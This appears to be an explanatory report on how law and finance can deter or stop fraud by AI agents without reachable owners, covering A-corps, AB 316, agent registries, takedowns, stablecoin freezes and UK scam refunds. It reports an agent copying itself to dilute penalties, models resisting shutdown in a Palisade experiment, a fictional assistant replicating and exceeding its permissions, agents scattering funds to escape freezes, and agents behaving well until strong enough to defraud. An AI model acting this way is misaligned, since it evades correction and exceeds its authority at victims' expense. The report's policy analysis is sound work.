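An agent can escape a penalty more easily by copying itself. Suppose the trading agent has 100 units, and the threat of losing them keeps it honest. It then makes ten copies of itself, gives each a wallet with 10 units, and shuts down. If a court catches one copy, it can take at most those 10 units and the 10 gained by manipulation. Manipulation is now worth 5.6 units to each copy, compared with 2 for lawful trading, so all ten have a reason to manipulate.

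Copying can also weaken the threat of shutdown, depending on the agent's goal. Arbel and colleagues distinguish between wanting something to happen and wanting to do it oneself. A person who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend climbs it. An agent with such a goal would lose something if a court shut it down, even if its copies survived. But if an agent's goal is only for money to reach a certain wallet, any copy can achieve it.

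Arbel and colleagues suggest that at least some current models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. They point to a Palisade experiment in which models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again if shut down.

They use identical twins, Anna and Betty, to explain what this means for the law. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. But if each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her own savings before a court can take them. To deter this pair, the court has to punish both. A penalty works only if it reaches everyone who shares the wrongdoer's goals, and a court that identifies wrongdoers only by name or body may miss some of them.

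AI agents would be much harder to sort in this way. In a story set in 2030, Arbel and colleagues describe a man who lets an AI assistant speed up his internet connection. It makes 17 copies of itself and brings in models from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because his home network has been using a defence contractor's access points without permission. Some of the agents involved no longer exist, and nobody recognises the one that approved the connection.

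Two kinds of identification would help the FBI. *Thin identity* connects an agent's actions to a human principal, much as banks must identify their customers. *Thick identity* identifies the agent itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals, so that a sanction falls on something that can change its behaviour in response.

Arbel and colleagues argue that thin identity, which links an agent's actions to a human principal, is not enough because the principal may be dead, judgment-proof, hard to find or outside the court's jurisdiction. Even a reachable principal cannot check every decision an agent makes. If a Walmart employee went on a killing spree, nobody would think suing Walmart was enough. The comparison explains why a direct sanction would be useful, but the police can arrest an employee and cannot arrest an AI agent, which has no body.

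### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose a new type of company, the *algorithmic corporation* or A-corp, to supply both kinds of identity. People would own it and AI agents would run it. It could hold property and make contracts, and anyone it harmed could sue it.

When somebody set up an A-corp, a managing agent would receive a secret digital key. The A-corp could not sign a contract, spend money or do anything else with legal effect without a certificate made with that key. The managing agent could give other agents narrower powers, such as the power to spend up to 100 dollars. The law would treat anything done with a valid certificate as an act of the A-corp, even if a subordinate agent had exceeded its instructions. A public registry would record the human owners and let banks and other businesses check certificates almost instantly.

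The registry provides thin identity by linking each certificate to a person. Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop without anyone deciding which agents belong together. Almost any goal requires money and computing power, which would belong to the A-corp. Its manager would have a strong reason to share control only with agents that had the same goals, because others could waste the money or incur fines. A-corps that chose badly would tend to go bankrupt, and over time those that survived would mostly act like single agents with consistent goals.

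This arrangement would reduce the problem of copies. If the ten trading copies belonged to one A-corp, a penalty for any of them would come out of the same 100 units, and they would again trade lawfully. The agent might respond by setting up ten A-corps, but Arbel and colleagues think registration and capital costs would discourage this. In the trading example, the capital requirement would have to be more than 28 units for each A-corp, so that a court could take more than 38, including the 10 gained by manipulation. At a 2% chance of detection, the requirement would have to be more than 388 units each.

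Certificates might deter fraud more than capital would, because they would make it easier to trace whoever was responsible. If the chance of detection and punishment rose to 90%, the penalty would have to exceed only 6.9 units, so a court could deter the agent just by taking back the 10 units it had gained. But a certificate shows only who carried out a transaction, so somebody would still have to notice the fraud and prove it.

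The A-corp would also help victims when an owner died, because the company would still exist and have its own money, so they could still sue it. The owner's stake would presumably pass to an heir. While alive, the owner would normally risk only what he had invested, but courts could make him pay more if he had left the A-corp with too little capital or used it to hide a fraud.

Nobody has tested whether A-corps would develop consistent goals, and those goals could be dishonest even if they were consistent. Competition rewards companies that make money, including those that commit fraud and get away with it. An A-corp might also trade honestly for years to build a good reputation, then take a large sum in deposits and send it to an unregistered wallet. Arbel and colleagues discuss the more general worry that an AI system might behave well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave. They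 answer that the law could confiscate an A-corp's property, but this would not recover deposits the A-corp had already sent elsewhere.

The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued that algorithms should be banned from running companies because such companies would be useful mostly for crime. Arbel and colleagues argue instead that giving agents a visible legal form would help prevent crime. How well this would work against fraud depends largely on whether the agents most likely to commit it would take on that form.

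### Agents that never register

Fraudsters have a reason not to register their agents. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration would not be enough. Agents can present false credentials, money launderers prefer anonymous partners, and some businesses would rather not know who they are dealing with. Many victims, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, never choose to deal with an agent.

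They therefore want the law eventually to require registration for any agent that takes economically significant actions. Businesses would have to check certificates, and those that failed to do so might share liability for the harm. (Whether the law should give unregistered agents some default legal status is a separate proposal.)

An unregistered agent would have no registered assets for a court to take, so it would lack the direct incentives that the scheme gives an A-corp. The scheme would instead make it harder for the agent to operate by threatening the companies that might serve it. Arbel and colleagues compare an agent outside the system to a person without a bank account. A stolen copy of a model can do nothing until someone runs it, and whoever wanted to run it would have to find a supplier willing to ignore the rules.

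Some suppliers would probably be willing, especially in countries that had not adopted the scheme. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that international coordination would be slow, but expect large economies' rules to put pressure on others. Agents running on their deployers' own computers would again escape most of this pressure.

The scheme has another weakness against investment scams. It would not impose new identity checks on people who act for themselves, so an agent that passed as a person would face only the checks that people face now. Many such scams already depend on passing as a person. A victim who believes he is chatting with a stranger has no reason to ask for an A-corp certificate. The messaging platform or the bank might ask for one, but only if it could tell that the customer was software.

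Compulsory registration would therefore work best for agents that honest people launch and later lose control of. The owner would have registered the agent before anything went wrong, and a court could still reach its money after the owner died. An agent launched to commit fraud would more likely stay unregistered, pose as a human and keep little money in its wallet at any one time.

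## Proposals to require an owner for every agent

Other proposals aim to ensure that a person or company is always responsible for what an agent does, rather than penalising the agent. One is already law in California, and another is a design for a national register of agents.

### California's AB 316

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) adds one section to the state's Civil Code, covering lawsuits against anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. The defendant may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff." The governor signed the bill in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

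Suppose a swindled investor sues the marketing firm whose agent took his money. The firm cannot argue in its defense that the agent acted on its own. It can still argue that it could not have foreseen the fraud, that its actions did not cause the loss, or that the developer was more to blame. The California Legislature expressly allowed defendants to present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce had worried that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about the AI system.

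Under the bill AB 316, a firm cannot defend itself by arguing that its agent acted by itself, but it may be able to argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. The firm could use the same logs to support either argument. In *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for lawmakers, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that developers and deployers cannot always foresee what a learning system will do. Courts may therefore struggle with liability rules that depend on foreseeability and blame, which the bill leaves in place.

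The law may not change the outcome of many cases. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) found no example of a defendant winning with the argument the law now bars. Its one example of a defendant trying it is from Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking a full-fare flight. The airline called the chatbot a "separate legal entity", but a tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars. The office of the bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, was more hopeful. Its *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) says the law "will help ensure there is accountability in cases where AI causes harm".

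AB 316 covers only civil claims, and it helps a victim only if she has somebody to sue. She cannot sue an unidentified deployer, and a judgment against a deployer abroad may be impossible to collect. If the deployer has died, she might be able to sue the estate, if it has any money. In all three cases the developer could be the only defendant within reach, and the developer of a general-purpose model has good arguments that the fraud was not foreseeable and that other people were at fault.

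The defendant is easy to identify in the largest American lawsuit so far over misbehaving agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 after the Hugging Face break-in and other alleged attacks. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. Those claims concern the company's own decisions, so blaming the agents would probably have been a weak defense even before AB 316.

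### A register with a person behind every agent

Blycha and colleagues propose an independent registry that would connect each AI agent to an identified person or company before anything goes wrong, so that a defendant can be found if it does. The registry is part of their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). Arbel and colleagues call this kind of link thin identity. Some governments have taken smaller steps. The European Union requires providers to register certain high-risk AI systems before selling them, but most agents probably fall outside those categories. Estonia is testing identity codes for AI agents, Singapore is exploring a version of the internet's domain name system to track them, and a draft law in Vietnam would let software have an electronic identity linked to its owner.

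AULA is more ambitious because registration would also limit what the agent can do. The public entry shows that the agent is registered, that an identified person is responsible for it and that nobody has revoked its authority, but it does not name the person. The registrar knows the name, discloses it when the law provides for that, and can refuse to register agents for anyone whose earlier agents lost their authority.

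The owner writes a mandate for the agent, partly in ordinary language and partly in code. A separate program, the *legal interlock*, compares each proposed act with the mandate before the agent carries it out. It can allow the act, deny it, refer it to a responsible person or forward it to the system that holds the agent's current legal status. The agent also carries a signed credential that expires, and businesses check it before dealing with the agent.

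The following example shows how this system might handle the newsletter agent that turned to fraud after its honest owner died. The amounts and the length of the credential are invented.

1. In January the owner registers the agent in his own name. Its mandate lets it send newsletters, charge each subscriber up to 20 dollars a month and pay its host. Its credential lasts 30 days, and he renews it each month.
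2. In June he dies. The register does not change, because nobody has told the registrar. The agent's usual payments are within its mandate, so the interlock still allows them.
3. In July the agent tries to take a deposit of 5,000 dollars for an imaginary investment. This is outside its mandate, so the interlock refers the request to the owner. He cannot answer, and the transaction stops there.
4. The credential expires and nobody renews it. Businesses that check credentials stop dealing with the agent.
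5. His executor reports the death, and the system revokes the agent's authority, along with any credentials the agent has passed on to other agents. An heir who wants the business can take over the registration.

The third step works only because the fraud was outside the mandate. If the agent had sold its subscribers a 20-dollar premium edition and never sent it, every payment would have been within the limit. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that a spending limit and a list of approved customers would both permit a pricing practice that misleads those customers. They propose having a person or an AI model judge the agent's acts against a plain-language standard, but this would not help after June if the owner had named himself as the judge.

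The fourth step depends on the owner renewing the credential by hand. AULA lets each owner set the terms on which authority lapses, and an agent whose credential renews automatically could keep operating after its owner dies. With monthly renewal by hand, the credential would last an average of 15 days after the owner's death, and at most 30. For an agent with savings like those in the OpenLife experiment, the credential would usually run out well before the money did. Daily renewal would cut the average to half a day, but many owners would surely tire of it and automate it.

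AULA's designers compare it with a catalogue of failures in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, an August 2026 report by the Gradient Institute for Australia's industry department. The report describes how people who review many requests from agents become tired or trust the machine too much, until they approve requests by reflex. These failures involve a living reviewer, so they do not show what should happen when the reviewer has died or their employer has dissolved. AULA's interlock is a partial answer because it can narrow an agent's powers when too many requests pile up. However, a cautious agent with no owner that seldom asked for permission would not trigger this.

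No one has shown that AULA works. Blycha and colleagues are running simulations but have not yet published the results or the detailed specification for presenting credentials. They also have an interest in its success, because they invite governments that want to build such a system to hold commercial discussions with them.

### Who gets an agent that has lost its owner

A register prevents some agents from becoming ownerless, but it does not determine who should own an agent that already has no owner. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) applies two old doctrines of property law to such agents. Under *accession*, the owner of a thing also owns what comes from it, so a calf belongs to the owner of the cow. Under *first possession*, an unowned thing belongs to the first person who takes control of it, so a wild fish belongs to whoever catches it.

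Fagan would use accession whenever somebody can trace the agent to its creator. If an untraceable agent runs on a server that only one person or company uses, he would also use accession and give the agent to that user. If an untraceable agent runs in the cloud, on machines that a large provider rents to many customers, he prefers first possession, under which the first party to gain decrypted access to the agent and take custody of it becomes the owner. He wants somebody to start maintaining the agent and paying tax on its income as soon as possible.

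Either rule could give an orphaned agent a reachable owner. The new owner would not be guilty of the agent's earlier frauds, but he could switch it off, and the threat of punishment would give him a reason to do so if it committed more. An agent on a dead man's home computer would presumably go to his heirs, while one on a rented server could be taken by anyone able to get into the server.

That could include another fraudster, who would hardly announce that he now owned a working scam.

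### Abandoning an agent on purpose

Fagan is concerned mainly with tax. He imagines a program that prepares simple tax returns and whose owner nobody can find. Its income may go untaxed, so it can undercut a competitor with a known owner. If each made $10 of profit on a return and the known owner paid 21% tax, the ownerless program could charge $2.10 less and still keep as much as its competitor. Customers who didn't care who owned the program would choose the cheaper one, and more owners would have a reason to hide.

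The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Fagan cites, asks why anyone would own an AI and pay tax on it when they could program it to serve them and then renounce it. People who want to avoid lawsuits have the same incentive to renounce their agents. Someone who does so but still secretly benefits from the agent is a hidden principal trying to appear absent.

First possession makes this trick riskier, because a stranger may take the agent. But the stranger would have to get past the agent's encryption, which a careful owner would make difficult. Capturing an agent may also cost more than the agent is worth. For such cases, Fagan proposes that governments or charities pay a bounty to whoever takes possession first. If capture cost $5,000 and the agent was worth $1,000, the bounty would have to exceed $4,000.

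A bounty that large might tempt people to release cheap agents anonymously and have a friend capture them. Bounty hunters would also need legal permission to enter a rented server, since otherwise they might commit a computer crime.

### When nobody will take the agent

Requiring an agent to have an owner or an appointed guardian fails if nobody will take either role. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) suggests making such an agent answerable itself. The paper treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can separate, so an agent could face sanctions without gaining the right to vote.

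Leibo and colleagues base their proposal on maritime law. A ship can do great harm while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so a claimant can sue the ship itself and have it arrested. If the owner does not come to court and settle, the court can sell the ship or its cargo to pay the claim. Leibo and colleagues think a court could similarly seize an agent's operating funds or "arrest" its core software. The agent would need a stable legal address, which might be an entry in a register or a cryptographic identity.

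If this status applied by default to any agent without a sponsor, victims would always have a defendant. Some hidden owners might also come forward, because an owner who wanted a valuable agent back would have to identify himself in court. The status would work less well against an agent with little money. The legal scholar Kevin Werbach's proposal for registering agents, which Blycha and colleagues describe, could help because its highest tier requires a surety bond, which could still pay victims after the owner had died.

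The objection to any form of AI personhood is that companies might use it to avoid liability, as Air Canada tried to do. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses quotes the legal scholar Michael Duffy's warning that those who profit from AI could end up avoiding liability for the harm it does. A default status could meet this objection if it applied only while no owner could be found and left any owner found later fully liable.

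### Companies without humans

An agent might also acquire a legal form through a company. According to Blycha and colleagues, no country has made an AI system a legal person. But Wyoming has let decentralised autonomous organisations register as limited liability companies since 2021, and the Marshall Islands also recognises them. In both places, the organisation is the legal person, and the software it uses is not.

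The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argues that software could direct a company under ordinary company law, without any new statute, because the company's operating agreement could give legal effect to whatever an algorithm decides. This would be a lawful way to create the humanless companies that Knobel warned about.

A company with no living, identified person behind it would be less useful to victims than the default status. Both would give victims something to sue, but a company could also sign contracts, hold property and shield the people who set it up. Requiring every company to have a living, identified person behind it would remove much of the danger, if someone checked periodically that the person was still alive.

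### Refusing to deal with unregistered agents

Supporters of registration say that banks, hosts and platforms should refuse to deal with agents that nobody sponsors. Blycha and colleagues report that some banks have already begun to block outside agents from customers' accounts. Jeff McMillan, formerly head of AI at Morgan Stanley, explains that banks have no agreed way to verify an agent or to decide who is liable for its mistakes. These blocks show that refusal is practical, but without a register, banks have to turn away legitimate agents too.

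Blycha and colleagues concede that refusing unregistered agents cannot stop anyone from copying an open-weight model onto hardware outside the system. It only limits what the copy can obtain from businesses that check registration. They expect the benefit to grow as a larger share of agents is registered.

Registration checks by only some businesses probably help more in banking than in hosting. A bank that checks protects its own customers, even if other banks don't check. Refusal by hosts achieves little until almost all of them take part, because an agent needs only one host. If 95 of 100 hosts refuse an unregistered agent, it can rent from any of the other five, and some services already accept cryptocurrency without asking who is paying.

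Blycha and colleagues argue that registration should be a condition of deployment from the start, because every agent released without it adds to the number the system does not cover. An agent whose owner died before the rule took effect would have nobody to register it, so its host would have to find a new owner or shut it down.

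## Stopping the fraud when there is no one to punish: takedowns, frozen money and duties on banks

Registers don't cover agents that fraudsters never register. Even with no defendant in custody, a government can disable the computers a fraud runs on, take the money, or make banks pay for the fraud they let through. All three methods are older than AI agents, and disabling computers has been tried on a large scale against a man the police could not arrest.

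### The GameOver Zeus takeover

In 2014 American prosecutors charged Evgeniy Bogachev, a 30-year-old from Anapa in Russia, with helping to run a botnet called GameOver Zeus. The software stole online banking passwords from the computers it infected, and criminals used the passwords to send the victims' money abroad. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* estimated that the network had between 500,000 and 1 million computers, about a quarter of them in the United States, and that the losses were over $100 million.

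Seizing a central server would not have stopped it, because the infected computers passed commands to one another. Instead, a federal court in Pittsburgh authorised the government to redirect the computers to substitute servers when they requested instructions. These servers recorded the computers' internet addresses, which helped the authorities warn the owners. Police forces from more than ten countries took part.

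About six weeks later, the department reported to the court that all or nearly all of the active infected computers were communicating only with the substitute server. Internet providers and victims had also cleaned up 31% of the infections, according to *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*. None of this required Bogachev to be present. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Reward Announced for Cyber Fugitive* later announced a reward of up to 3 million dollars for information leading to his arrest or conviction. The department believed he was still in Russia.

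The criminals began again on 10 July, roughly five weeks after the takedown, when researchers spotted emails spreading a new version of the malware (Krebs on Security, 2014). According to Sophos' *Gameover Zeus Re-Emerges Without Peer-to-Peer Capability*, the criminals still did not control the original network, so they had to start infecting computers from scratch. Help Net Security's *New Gameover Zeus variant steadily rebuilds downed botnet* reports that new infections grew steadily until 25 July.

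### How long a takedown lasts

The effects of more recent takedowns have faded faster. Tycoon 2FA, a service that rents fake login pages to criminals, accounted for 62% of the phishing attempts that Microsoft blocked in 2025, according to SecurityWeek. In early March 2026 Europol and Microsoft announced the seizure of 330 of its web domains. CrowdStrike's *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown* reports that activity fell to a quarter of its earlier level on 4 and 5 March, then recovered. Trend Micro's *Lumma Stealer Returns* reports that the password-stealing program Lumma, taken down in May 2025, was back to its usual number of targets by July. CrowdStrike and Trend Micro counted attacks on their own customers, so their figures may not match the totals.

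The most likely explanation for the difference is how hard it was to replace what the authorities took. The GameOver Zeus gang had been collecting infected computers since about 2011, whereas a new web domain costs a few dollars. An AI agent is also easy to replace, since its deployer can install the same software on another server. The deployer would lose more if the takedown destroyed the only record of several hundred conversations with victims that had each taken weeks to develop.

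In all three cases, people who were still free rebuilt what had been taken down. An agent with no owner has nobody to do this for it. If its host deletes the server, the fraud ends unless the agent has already copied itself elsewhere. A takedown could therefore last longer against such an agent, even though there is nobody to punish.

### Taking money without convicting its owner

A court can also take the proceeds of a crime without convicting anyone. In American civil forfeiture, the government sues the property itself and generally has to prove only that the property is more likely than not connected to a crime. The government must give notice to anyone who might own the property. Anyone who wants it back has to claim it, and if nobody does, the court can award it to the government by default. The case against the Prince Group's bitcoin is a civil forfeiture.

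Forfeiture is easier when the owner is absent. A dead owner cannot contest it, although his heirs might, and a hidden owner must either identify himself to a court or lose the money.

Forfeiture is harder when the owner is blameless, because it normally requires a crime, even though it doesn't require a conviction. If an agent running a newsletter turned to fraud after its honest owner died, his heirs could argue that no fraud took place in law because no human had the guilty mind that fraud requires. Victims might do better with a civil claim for the return of money they paid by mistake, which doesn't depend on anyone's guilt. A legislature could also allow courts to confiscate money obtained by deception, whether by a person or an AI agent.

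### Freezing a stablecoin

A forfeiture order is of little use if the money has already moved, so investigators try to freeze it first. Their chances of freezing cryptocurrency depend heavily on which kind the agent holds.

A *stablecoin* is a cryptocurrency designed to keep a constant value, usually one dollar. The largest ones, Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC, each have a company behind them that issues the coins and holds reserves to back them. The company also keeps administrator powers over the smart contract that records who owns what. A freeze works roughly as follows:

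1. A victim reports the fraud, and investigators follow the payment through the public blockchain to the address that now holds the coins.
2. They send the issuer a court order, or an urgent request that it may choose to accept.
3. The issuer adds the address to a blacklist in the coin's contract.
4. The contract checks the blacklist whenever someone tries to move coins, and rejects any transfer from that address. The owner still has the secret key, but it no longer moves the money.
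5. A court decides who should get the coins. Tether can destroy the frozen ones and issue the same number to a wallet that the authorities control.

Investigators never need to know who owns the address. In June 2025 American prosecutors filed a civil forfeiture complaint against about $225.3 million in USDT. Tether had helped to freeze the money, which prosecutors said came from investment scams.

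Bitcoin has no issuer and no blacklist. The computers that maintain its records accept any transfer signed with the right secret key, and no company can instruct them all to refuse one. To stop bitcoin in a self-custodied wallet from moving, the police have to obtain the key, or wait until the coins reach an exchange that can freeze them. (Ether is the same in this respect, and nobody could close Tornado Cash's immutable pools either.)

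An agent may be worse than a person at hiding a key. A person can write it on paper and bury it, but an agent that makes its own payments needs the key somewhere its software can use it. Police who seize the server might find it. The sealed processors that Spore.fun used would make the key much harder to extract.

### What an agent has to buy

So nobody can disable some agents' wallets, but money is only useful to an agent that can spend it. Gong (2026) points out in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that software cannot simply become a customer in conventional finance, where banks check identities and open accounts. In decentralised finance, which runs on smart contracts, a wallet controlled by software can already trade without these checks.

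Many of the new payment systems for agents use stablecoins, which an issuer can freeze. Coinbase's x402, for example, lets an agent pay with them for data and digital services over the web. An agent could reduce the risk by keeping its savings in bitcoin and converting a little at a time. An agent in the OpenLife experiment cost about 15 dollars a day, so if it converted a week's spending money at a time, it would lose at most about 105 dollars in a freeze.

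An agent can also move money faster than the police can freeze it. TRM Labs' *Autonomous AI Agents and Financial Crime* warns that an agent could spread funds across dozens of addresses and several blockchains before a human noticed. If the police needed two days to obtain a freeze and the agent converted its takings every hour, the freeze would catch at most an hour's takings. TRM sells software for tracing cryptocurrency, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. But it also argues that investigators can follow the money to the exchanges and dealers where somebody cashes it out.

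That does not help with an orphaned agent that spends its proceeds only on computing power, because it may never use an exchange that checks identities. The company that sells it computing power is then a better target than its wallet.

Most fraud victims keep their money in a bank, though, and the payment has to leave the bank before an agent can do anything with it.

### The UK's reimbursement rule

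In an *authorised push payment* (APP) scam, a fraudster persuades somebody to send him money from their bank account. Because the customer approved the payment, British banks used to be able to refuse a refund. Many large banks joined a voluntary code. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, reports that in 2023 the code's members reimbursed 68% of the money their customers lost, compared with 17% at most other banks.

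Since 7 October 2024, reimbursement has been compulsory for most such payments between UK accounts. The victim's bank must refund eligible victims up to 85,000 pounds per claim, normally within five business days, and can deduct an excess of up to 100 pounds. It then recovers half of the refund from the bank that received the money. It can refuse to refund customers who were grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a clear warning. But it cannot refuse on that ground, or deduct the excess, if a customer's vulnerability materially affected their ability to protect themselves.

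Suppose an agent persuades a woman to send 20,000 pounds to a money mule's account. If her bank deducts the full excess of 100 pounds, she gets 19,900 pounds back, and each bank bears 9,950. If she had sent 120,000 pounds, the banks would have to refund only 85,000 (42,500 each, ignoring the excess), and she would lose at least 35,000. If she had moved the money to her own account at a cryptocurrency exchange and sent it on from there, neither bank would ordinarily have to refund anything. Payments abroad are also excluded.

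The banks owe the refund whether the fraudster is in prison, abroad or dead. But the rule covers only scams in which "a person uses a fraudulent or dishonest act" to deceive the consumer, so a bank might argue that an agent with a blameless owner is not a person, and that no person was dishonest. The bank would struggle to prove this about an anonymous scammer, and a regulator would probably be unsympathetic, but changing a few words would remove the doubt. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation on the policy for December 2026.

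### Whether the rule reduced fraud

Banks refunded 316 million pounds in the first 18 months, 88% of the money lost in qualifying claims, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). Consumers made about 438,300 claims, of which 301,500 qualified. Banks rejected only 3% of claims for customer carelessness. In the first quarter of 2026, refunds reached 72.6 million pounds, the highest quarterly total so far.

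The 88% figure excludes scams the rule does not cover. When Frontier Economics included many of them, it found that the share of losses refunded had risen from 54% to 65%.

Refunds compensate victims but take nothing from the fraudster, so the rule reduces his income only if it makes banks stop more payments. Frontier found that the value of APP scams was about 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall equivalent to £73 million a year. The pattern across banks suggests that the rule was a significant cause. The five banks with the highest rates of scam money received, relative to their size, cut those rates by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%. Receiving banks had generally paid nothing before the rule, so those with the most mule accounts had the most to lose from it.

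UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, disagrees about the trend and says that APP fraud rose by 19% in 2025. It counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier counts it when the victim sends the money and includes only scams reported within six months. Frontier's method is better for judging a rule that began on a particular date, but it misses many investment scams, which victims can take 18 months to report. An AI agent that can spend a long time on each victim would be good at these scams. The evidence that the rule reduced quick scams is fairly strong, but it's too early to know whether it reduced slow ones.

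The rule applies Becker's arithmetic to banks instead of fraudsters. Frontier cites survey evidence that about half of APP scam victims seek reimbursement. If banks refund 88% of what those victims lose, they pay about 44 pence for every pound lost to qualifying scams. A bank can therefore expect to pay for much of the fraud that passes through it, whereas the police charge someone in only about one in 220 recorded frauds.

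### Duties on other companies

Banks complain that they pay for a problem that starts elsewhere, and the regulator's figures, which Frontier quotes, support them. About 69% of APP scams, accounting for 30% of the money lost, begin on online platforms. Another 12%, accounting for 31% of the money, begin with phone calls or texts. Neither the platforms nor the phone companies have to contribute to refunds under the British rule.

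Australia's Scams Prevention Framework is meant to cover all three industries. It requires companies to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, report, disrupt and respond to scams, with fines that can exceed 50 million Australian dollars. Parliament passed it in February 2025, but the duties apply to an industry only once the responsible minister has designated it. Unlike British victims, Australians would not get an automatic refund. A victim would have to show that a company had failed in its duties, which may be difficult without access to the bank's monitoring system. But a messaging platform that ignored reports about an agent could be liable as well as the bank.

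Since 1 September 2025, the UK has also had a criminal offence of failure to prevent fraud. A large organisation commits it if an employee, agent or other associated person commits a fraud intending to benefit the organisation or its clients, and the organisation lacked reasonable procedures to prevent it. Prosecutors do not have to show that the directors knew about the fraud, and the fine is unlimited.

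This offence probably doesn't solve the problem of the blameless principal yet, because it requires an associated *person* to have committed a fraud, and "agent" here means a person who acts for the company. If a company's software deceives customers and no human intended it, there is no underlying fraud for the company to have failed to prevent. The offence also applies only to organisations that meet two of three tests: more than 250 employees, turnover above 36 million pounds and assets above 18 million pounds. The small marketing firm whose agent swindles investors would escape on both grounds. The offence that Australia is considering for AI developers would avoid the need for a human fraudster if it covered harm done by the model itself.

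### What it costs

Screening payments for fraud also stops some honest ones. After the British rule took effect, about 116 pounds in every million sent through the main payment system went to APP scams. If the same proportion of payments were scams, and a bank's software caught 90% of them while wrongly stopping one honest payment in 1,000, then out of a million payments it would stop 104 scams and about 1,000 honest payments, or nearly ten honest payments for each scam. A delayed payment is usually a nuisance, but it can be serious for someone buying a house that day. Frontier found more friction for riskier payments and customers, but limited evidence of serious harm.

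Stablecoin freezes carry a similar risk with fewer safeguards, because an issuer can sometimes act before any court has reviewed the evidence. An honest trader who sold something to a fraudster could have his savings frozen, but he can at least complain. If the authorities wrongly freeze the wallet of an honest agent whose owner has died, the agent may run out of money before anyone notices the mistake.

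Some banks may decide that refusing a customer is cheaper than monitoring one. Companies and others told Frontier that payment firms might stop serving riskier customers, but Frontier found no clear evidence that this had caused material harm. Banks might plausibly refuse people who let AI agents make their payments, since some already block outside agents.

Frontier puts the banks' extra costs, mostly for detection and prevention, at between 44 and 56 million pounds a year. Their total spending on refunds has not changed, because a fall in fraud offset the higher refund rate, although one firm's refunds rose by the equivalent of 2.6% of its revenue. Larger firms described the costs as manageable but mentioned pressure on their margins. Banks will presumably recover some of the money through fees, so careful customers would help pay for refunds to careless ones. That may be a fair price for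 protection against software that can deceive almost anyone.

The largest uncertainty is how much fraud moved to payments the rule doesn't cover. Losses on international payments, which the rule excludes, rose from 21 million pounds in 2023 to 60 million in 2025. Frontier's main estimate is that the rule's benefits exceed its costs by 17 to 29 million pounds a year. If the rule caused all of the international increase, and if slow scams fell as much as quick ones, the estimate falls to between a loss of 4 million and a gain of 8 million. Frontier still thinks the benefits exceed the costs, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule.

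Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges also rose, from roughly 59 million pounds to 153 million. They were already growing before the rule, and Frontier's measure of APP fraud includes many of them, so it would be wrong to subtract the whole increase. But a self-funding agent would want to be paid in cryptocurrency, so for that kind of fraud the rule's biggest weakness is that it excludes exchanges.

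### When lower profits discourage a launch

Takedowns and freezes are forms of incapacitation. They work even if the agent has no knowledge of them and does not respond to threats, which is a major advantage when there is nobody to threaten. But somebody has to find each agent and act against it, usually after it has cheated people. An effective threat, by contrast, prevents frauds from happening, so nobody has to investigate them.

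The two overlap when a person who is thinking of launching an agent expects it to fail. In Becker's terms, blocked payments reduce the income from the crime. The expected profit from a launch is roughly

$$\Pi = V(1-b)(1-s) - C$$

where $V$ is the money that victims try to send, $b$ is the share that banks block, $s$ is the share of the rest that the authorities seize or freeze, and $C$ is the cost of running the fraud. Suppose that victims try to send 20,000 dollars in a month, banks block half of it, and the authorities freeze a fifth of what remains. The fraudster receives 8,000. If his only cost is 450 dollars for an agent like OpenLife's, he makes 7,550 dollars and has every reason to continue. Banks and police together would have to stop nearly 98% of the money before he made a loss. A scam compound that spent 15,000 dollars on staff, guards and bribes to bring in the same 20,000 would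 make a loss once they stopped more than 25%.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a drop in income that would close a human operation might barely affect an automated one, because agents cost little to run.

Cutting a fraudster's income does more to discourage him from launching agents when he also has to pay for something that banks can take away, such as mule accounts. An account that costs him 1,000 dollars is a good investment if it receives 10,000 dollars before the bank closes it, but he loses money if it receives only 800, and a cheaper or more persuasive agent does not help him. The large reductions at the worst British receiving banks suggest that pressure on mule accounts can work, although a fraudster who persuades victims to buy cryptocurrency does not need them.

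Low profits can deter hidden and out-of-reach principals, even those certain they will never be arrested, because they expect to profit and will notice if they don't. Blameless principals never planned a fraud, so low profits cannot deter them. For an orphaned agent, low profits can only incapacitate it by leaving it unable to pay its host, and they do so only if its owner left it little money.

An influence operation has no takings for a bank to block, so reducing profits does nothing to its sponsor either.
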